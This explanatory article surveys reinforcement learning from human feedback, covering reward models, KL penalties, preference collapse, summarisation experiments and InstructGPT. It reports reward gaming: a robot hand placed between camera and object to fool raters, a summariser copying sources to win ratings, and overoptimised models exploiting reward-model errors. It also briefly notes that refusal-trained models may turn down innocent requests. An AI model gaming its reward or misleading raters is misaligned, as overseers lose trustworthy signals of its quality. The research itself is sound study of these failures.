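# Using human ratings to train AI on tasks with no objective test

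## How ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. This works without human help when a computer can calculate the reward, as it can with the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write such a calculation for the quality of a summary, a piece of advice or a story. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead bases the reward on people's judgements. Raters judge a sample of the system's output, developers train a second model to predict how raters would judge the rest, and those predictions serve as the reward. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning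 from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

### A backflip and a robot hand

The standard form of the method goes back to an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which anyone can recognise but hardly anyone could define in terms of joints and torques. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. Meanwhile, it had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but they said the resulting flip was much less elegant.

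The researchers rated the backflip themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, so this is close to a best case. A harder test in the same paper used hired contractors and tasks that had a true reward, which was not used in training. On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game confuse people. In the driving game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the game's own score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

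In a well-known failure from the same line of work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that raters thought it was grasping it. The training procedure had worked as designed, since raters preferred clips that looked like a grasp and the robot learned to produce them. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

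### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that the AI researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria. Someone can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Most real work falls somewhere between these two extremes.

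Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge. Nobody can write down the rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everybody gets it right. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group. They consider drawing conclusions from a body of research both fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The backflip is fuzzy but easy to judge, like the bus. The grasp isn't fuzzy, because the simulator could have determined whether the hand was holding the object, but the raters couldn't see whether it was. Their ratings failed because of this, not because they had a different but legitimate taste.

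*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the two-way split, comparing it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The complaint is fair, since a task that is expensive to check differs a good deal from one where nobody knows what a check would look like. Ratings are also not the only way to train on a fuzzy task. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that although it may be hard to say whether a document on company culture is good, a firm can measure its later effect on something like profit. Many other causes affect such measurements, and they take much longer to collect than ratings, which arrive in seconds.

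Ratings give a fuzzy task a number that a training procedure can increase. The number is objective only in the sense that it is repeatable. If a second group of similar raters were asked the same question about the same two answers, roughly the same share should choose the first answer, and a fitted reward model gives the same answer the same score each time. This repeatability is not evidence that the ratings are correct. A second group of raters watching the robot hand through the same camera would presumably have approved the same clips, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the first group's ratings.

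The problem arises because the rating criterion can differ from the underlying goal. The underlying goal is what the developer or user wants from an answer, and the rating criterion is what raters judge, given the question, instructions, time and information they have. For the robot, the underlying goal was to grasp the object, but the rating criterion was whether it appeared to do so from one angle.

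### Collecting the ratings

Raters can score each answer on its own, say 4 out of 5, or compare two answers to the same request. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. On the robotics tasks, comparisons also produced a better reward model, because true rewards varied widely in size and predicting an exact total is harder than predicting which of two totals is larger. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons have nonetheless become the norm. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on them and keeps scores as extra data.

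Comparisons and scores each lose information. A comparison doesn't record how good the answers are, so raters who pick the less bad of two useless answers leave the same record as raters who pick the better of two excellent ones. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Anthropic's early interface for rating Claude had eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral middle. Developers typically reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a slight one. Scores record how good each answer is but lose fine differences. Two answers that both get a 4 count as equal, even if every rater would pick the same one when forced to choose. Scores also depend on how generous the rater is.

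It also matters who does the rating. Annotator feedback comes from people a company pays to judge answers under written instructions. These instructions can run to many pages, and Lambert notes that outsiders don't normally see them. An early exception was the set OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a model it trained with RLHF. User feedback comes from people using the product, who click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Users know what they wanted from the answer, which annotators have to guess. But nobody tells users what a thumbs-up is supposed to mean, only some users click, and a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't compare it with another.

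User feedback is cheaper than data from paid annotators. Lambert puts a typical contract for annotators' data at around $500,000, and says much of the first batches is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they are asking for. Casper and colleagues expect these costs to push companies towards free data from users, and warn that such data can be biased or deliberately poisoned.

### Fitting the reward model

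A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Developers need one because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of the system's experience, and people are too slow to reward all of it directly. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

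P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference in points between two players to predict who will win. To fit the reward model, the developer computes the probability it gives to each choice that raters made, then adjusts the model to make those choices as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected).

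Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They also let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they left the pair out of the data.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If 55 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is the same whether all 100 are nearly indifferent or 55 love A and 45 detest it.

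Giving each answer a single score also assumes that the group's preferences are consistent. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. Real groups can prefer C to A, and then no set of scores fits all three preferences. Lambert objects more broadly that people's preferences drift, change with the framing of the question, and mix honesty, tone, length and taste, all of which a reward model reduces to one number.

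### Training against the reward model

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the language model to get the highest predicted score. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out where that leads. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that maximises the score perfectly will give the first answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which also keeps the training close to the kind of text on which they fitted the reward model:

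objective = expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For each answer the trained model gives, the calculation divides the answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase the reward.

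The best possible solution to this problem has an exact form. For each answer y to a given request,

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof, and the idea behind it is simple enough. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. So the quantity r − β log(trained probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer, and solving that for the trained probability gives the formula. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

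Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two answers to a request. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.20, the logarithm of 55/45. Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that β is 0.1. The gap divided by β is about 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4, so the trained model gives the longer answer about 7.4 times as often as the shorter one. It therefore gives the longer answer 88% of the time, even though only 55% of raters preferred it.

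Where the starting model has no lean of its own, the general rule is that training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The same arithmetic for other values, assuming training reaches the optimum, gives these shares for the longer answer:

| Raters preferring the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
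| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern, in which a 70% majority grows to more than 99% at β = 0.1. They call the extreme case preference collapse, and stress that even a reward model that reproduced the raters' proportions exactly would produce the same result.

Whether this counts as damage depends on the goal. If the longer answer is slightly better, and the 55% reflects raters correctly but faintly noticing this, the developer should be pleased that the model almost always gives it. But if the request was to suggest a drink and raters were split between coffee and tea, a model that suggests coffee 88% of the time misrepresents their preferences. The worst case is when raters prefer longer answers for reasons unrelated to quality, because a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores will also do so on requests that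 no rater saw.

The 88% is also what training would reach if it ran to completion, and real runs may stop well short of it. The result depends on the starting model too, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cautions in general terms. If the starting model in the example had given the longer answer only 12% of the time, the trained one would have ended near 50%. Fitted reward models are often inaccurate, and Xiao and colleagues allow that β may then partly correct the scale of the rewards. In that case, the amplification would be less of a concern than the table suggests.

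In theory, with the penalty, any answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training will drift towards fewer and fewer answers when rewards are pass-or-fail, β is small and the model cannot represent the optimum exactly. This is a qualitative prediction from the mathematics and still needs to be tested experimentally.

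Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which encourages varied answers. At its optimum, the model favours each answer in the same proportion as the raters do. The penalty reduced the mismatch between model and raters by 29% on one small language model and 41% on another. In its basic form it also made some of the text incoherent (one output keeps repeating the word "thank"), so they had to exclude answers that the starting model considered very improbable.

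### Where the goal gets lost

Casper and colleagues sort the failures of RLHF by its three steps: collecting human feedback, training the reward model and training the final system. The feedback step is worth splitting in two, because rewriting a question and finding a better-informed rater fix different problems. That makes four points at which training can depart from its intended goal.

The question put to raters can affect the result of training. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a description of one or two sentences for each task. For a simulated robot called Ant, they asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and the human choices then trained it better than simulated choices computed from the task's true reward. The instruction improved the outcome in this case, but a poorly chosen one can do harm. If raters are asked which answer is friendlier when the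 goal is accuracy, even flawless raters will supply data about the wrong thing. In 2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the result.

Raters may understand a good question and still get it wrong, because they lack information, as with the robot hand, or because they hurry. Companies often pay them per example, which encourages them to hurry. Improving the reward model would not have fixed the robot hand, because the model would only have become better at predicting the ratings of people fooled by an illusion. The white lines worked because they changed what the raters could see.

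A reward model can be wrong even when the ratings are sound. It learns from a finite sample, so it may pick up a feature that only happens to accompany the chosen answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases of reward models to their training data and concludes that the standard procedure magnifies subtle quirks in that data. It proposes adding pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature is marked as the worse one. A reward model can also become outdated during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the reward model for the game Pong captured only part of the true reward. The resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to endless rallies of the same repeated moves. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training helps prevent this.

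The last stage is optimisation. The 55-to-88 example belongs here, because the proportions would change even if the question, the raters and the reward model were all faultless. With harder training, the system also finds answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for training past the point where a higher predicted rating still means a better answer, and experiments with summaries have measured how it progresses. The remedies at this stage are to increase β or stop training earlier, but neither can fix a badly chosen question.

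### Ratings beside automatic checks

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" (reprinted in Willison, 2024). He meant that it gives high scores to answers of the kind raters seem to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. He contrasted this with the objective reward of winning a game, and asked how anyone would give such a reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. He also said that nobody had yet convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at scale.

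That last point now looks somewhat too clear-cut. Developers now also train language models on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. They still use ratings for tasks where no such check exists. Lambert describes developers using preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

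The line between tasks that need human judgement and tasks a program can check is now rather blurred. Some comparisons no longer need a rater. For example, a developer can request a description of the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without it, then have a program check which answer follows the instruction and record that one as chosen. For fuzzier judgements, experts write rubrics that break the judgement into smaller criteria, each scored separately.

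Bowkis and colleagues doubt that, as some people expect, training on enough checkable tasks will make models good at fuzzy ones without ratings. They grant that models already write well, but think this is better explained by direct training on similar tasks, with human feedback or the model's own critiques as the signal. Their argument is about plausibility, and settling it would require training records that companies keep private. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern training after the initial stage. As a result, he says, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves in the way the instructions to its annotators were meant to produce.

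## Summaries, and how far a rating can be optimised

Summarising was one of the first language tasks for which researchers trained models with human ratings. Every summary leaves something out, and readers differ on what should go. One may want the main facts in as few words as possible, while another would like an extra sentence about why the writer is upset. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on the better of two summaries only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%, even though they had thought hard about what makes a good summary.

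### What word overlap misses

ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a person's reference summary of the same text. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result, but sharing words with a reference is weak evidence of quality. A summary loses points if it uses different but equally good words. If it mixes up who left whom, it keeps nearly all its points because the words haven't changed. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed people's roles in summaries this way, their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

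ROUGE stopped predicting raters' choices as the summaries got better. When raters compared two summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained with human ratings, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### The summariser that copied

A year earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had tried to replace ROUGE with human ratings in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2, a small model by later standards, to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Workers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of a text, and the researchers fitted a reward model to about 60,000 such choices.

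Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found this worrying, and they saw the reason when they looked at the summaries. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Simply taking the first three sentences of the text, with no model, beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

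Copying had an advantage. The instructions called a summary bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, and a sentence lifted from the text is usually true. They didn't tell raters to mark copying down. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

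However, this doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters worked faster by mainly checking for copying. Seeing whether a sentence appears in the source takes a moment, whereas judging whether a paraphrase is faithful means reading the source properly. These raters would then have been judging summaries more by whether the sentences appeared in the source than by how useful the summaries were.

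The same pool of raters judged the finished model, so its 96% win rate couldn't reveal the problem. Agreement rates were a better clue. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, where chance agreement is 25%, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only 38% of the time (the paper's main text gives 46%). Despite its faults, ROUGE scored the copying model slightly below the imitating one on both sources.

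### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, put much of their effort into the ratings. They also trained their models only on Reddit posts. On news articles, their raters too preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, so the researchers examined 20 of the most lopsided cases. The references were bullet-point highlights from the news sites. Thirteen left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters in the 2019 experiment may therefore have had better reasons for rejecting some references than their preference for copied text suggests.

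The Reddit data consisted of posts whose authors had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). From about 3 million posts, the researchers kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. Raters made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and producing the training set took them thousands of hours.

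The researchers hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush. New raters had paid training, where they sometimes saw straight away which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers didn't keep raters who were too slow or disagreed too often. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

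On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. On part of the training data, taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one rating per pair, because it wanted more pairs.

This effort made the raters good at applying the researchers' idea of a good summary. That is a reasonable aim when the idea is sound and few people would object to it. Where people disagree about the right behaviour, Stiennon and colleagues warn against using researchers' judgements as the standard and recommend involving the groups the system affects.

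Training on ratings improved the summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a rating-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times the size. For a rating-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. Raters gave this larger model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written ones.

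The human summaries in the comparison were written by Reddit users summing up their own posts, not by professional editors. The researchers also couldn't afford to have raters spend as many hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate as they spent rating. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings beats imitating the summaries already on Reddit, but not how it would compare with imitating better ones.

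### When predicted reward and preference part

To test how far a reward model can be optimised, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of theirs, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Raters compared each summariser's output with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

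The over-trained summaries use the same odd phrases whatever the post was about, such as "stubbornly postponees" and "negatively effecting", and end by begging for help, often spelled "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of the post. These samples come from a model with a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, while the team's two main models had values of 14 and 18.

Another of their tests suggests where the begging may have come from. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model of the same size as the one in the over-training test scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships, where people usually do want advice, so a question at the end was probably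 associated with good summaries. This error matters little while the summariser seldom adds such a question where it doesn't belong, but heavy training makes the summariser add it everywhere.

An automatic score would have had the same problem. The team also tried best-of-n, which means drawing n summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE as the score, quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than with any of their reward models.

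### A reward model in place of the raters

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping this rise and fall in detail, because each point on the curve needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had improved.

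They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gold scores well, with the starting model's average score set to zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The number a sets the initial benefit of optimisation, and b determines how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Both have to be fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then checked it against a new experiment with n up to 60,000, where it still fitted. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite, but they found no alternative that fitted better.

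For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an illustration. The curve d(1 − 0.2d) rises until d = 2.5, where the true gain is 1.25, and is back to zero at d = 5. At the peak the KL divergence is 2.5², or 6.25. The fraction (n − 1)/n is nearly 1 for large n, so ln n must be about 7.25, which gives roughly 1,400 samples. The other rows follow in the same way:

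| Samples per request (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

In this example, 16 samples already give almost 80% of the possible gain, and it would take about 200 billion samples to wipe the gain out. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe, because it would need an impractical amount of computation long before the answers became worthless.

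Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The model that wrote "pls halp" had reached about 250, which best-of-n could match only with around 10^109 samples. But equal KL values don't mean equal damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when results were plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

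Random noise in the proxy's scores would not explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy's score were the true quality plus noise, both following a bell curve and unrelated to each other. High-scoring answers would then be partly good and partly lucky, but the true score would keep rising. If quality and noise varied equally, half of any predicted gain would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving higher scores for length well past the point where it helps.

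Larger proxies helped. In reinforcement learning, *b* shrank as the proxy grew while *a* stayed nearly constant, so the peak was higher and came later. More comparisons also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, though they tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

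A simulated rater can show how a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not whether those labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If they had fitted a gold model to the choices of the 2019 raters, the gold score would probably have risen as the summariser copied more. They also mention that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and its proxies make the same mistakes, the measured fall in the gold score will be too small.

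### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The standard defence is the KL penalty. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful text without the penalty, and it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". A penalty clearly works better than unlimited training, but it may work no better than stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two had the same effect, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. They caution that other training settings might change this result.

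Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The starting model then gives an answer whose score is about 1,000 too high once in a million times. If training raises that to once in a hundred, the average reward goes up by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. An answer scored 100,000 too high comes up once in ten billion times, and raising that to once in ten thousand also adds about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.0013. Larger errors therefore give the same gain in reward at a smaller KL divergence. Nearly all the answers stay as they were, so the true quality barely changes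 while the average reward can be made arbitrarily high. With an exponential tail, the error of 1,000 would have a chance of e^(−1000), and making it appear once in a hundred times would require a KL divergence of about 10.

The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, perhaps with real improvement. They worry more about developers holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a model can then gain reward by making its rare errors more extreme.

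They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Most sets of scores were close to a bell curve, although one set, from random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. A search found some strings with unusually high scores, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. On this evidence, the heavy-tailed failure is possible in theory, but nobody has yet observed it in a language reward model.

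Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the answers better without limit. Yet the gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are related to quality, so the answers that the reward model overrates also tend to be bad. The Reddit summaries fit this explanation, since the phrases that earned too much reward also made the summaries worse. The proof doesn't apply in such cases, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

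### Remedies

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score doesn't indicate when, because it keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. The developer has to show raters samples from different stages of training, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

Another option is to collect fresh ratings during training, which also helped with the game Pong. Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model 19 times in a run. Raters preferred the resulting summaries of news articles 65% of the time over those from a model trained only on ratings collected at the start. Fresh ratings made no difference on two easier tasks, continuing a story cheerfully and continuing it with vivid description. Collecting ratings during training also made careless raters harder to catch. By the time Scale AI had identified one, the reward model had often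 already been trained on some of that person's choices. This is why the 2020 team collected ratings in large batches.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh ratings should help in theory. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 × b × d, and doubling that gain takes sixteen rounds. The calculation relies on two assumptions they didn't test, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh ratings also can't fix a habit that the raters share, as with the summariser that copied its sources despite having fresh ratings throughout.

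Developers can also fit several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. Such an ensemble helps when the models make different mistakes, since an answer then has to score well with all of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which ensembles and similarly cautious scoring reduced the damage from over-optimisation. But reward models that learn from the same ratings may share a fault, and an ensemble fitted to posts asking for advice might well reward "What should I do?".

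Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward rules out their worst case. But a cap can cause other problems when extreme values are real. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### Newer models

Aouad and colleagues note that a 2024 study found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

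Their own work repeats the gold-model experiment with newer models and asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the human, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, covering 1,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, including some about code and mathematics. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

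√min(log M, K)

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so however a developer uses the ratings, the result can't be better than the best of those answers. The expected quality of the best of 2M random draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2M. A limit on KL divergence sets a second ceiling, which grows with √K, and the lower ceiling applies.

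Extra comparisons therefore bring quickly diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons raises the first ceiling by only 41%. There is also little point in letting the KL divergence grow much faster than log M, because the ratings can't support further gains and overoptimisation becomes more likely. The formula gives the possible gain but doesn't predict how steeply quality falls if a developer optimises too far.

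The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured scores, and it held up when the researchers added noise to the gold model's choices. They tested it with best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers by predicted reward, so their results don't show how well it carries over to full reinforcement learning. The proxies are also small by 2026 standards.

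## Assistant answers scored by hired raters

Raters of summaries know roughly what to look for, but raters of a general assistant have to judge stories, emails, facts and career advice by the same broad question of which answer is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied OpenAI's method for summaries to this much wider job. They built their models, called InstructGPT, from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a user asks. In one of their examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and GPT-3 replies with three more requests for stories.

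### The raters behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, so they favoured people who judged answers much as they did. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

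Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and over 96% were in English. The contractors first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, including some requests they had written themselves. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so it is much faster than showing raters one pair at a time. But those comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons for a request in one step.

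Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed on summaries. A second group, which hadn't taken the screening test or supplied training data, agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The model therefore hadn't just learned the tastes of 40 particular people, although both groups came from the same vendors.

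Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The small model's result mostly shows how poorly GPT-3 suited the task without further training, not that the small model had as much knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

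### Helpful in training, truthful in evaluation

While labelling the training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. Ouyang and colleagues say the second order reflects what they care about. They used the first because a model that puts harmlessness above the user's request has to refuse some requests, and they hadn't decided which. The right amount of refusal varies between applications, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

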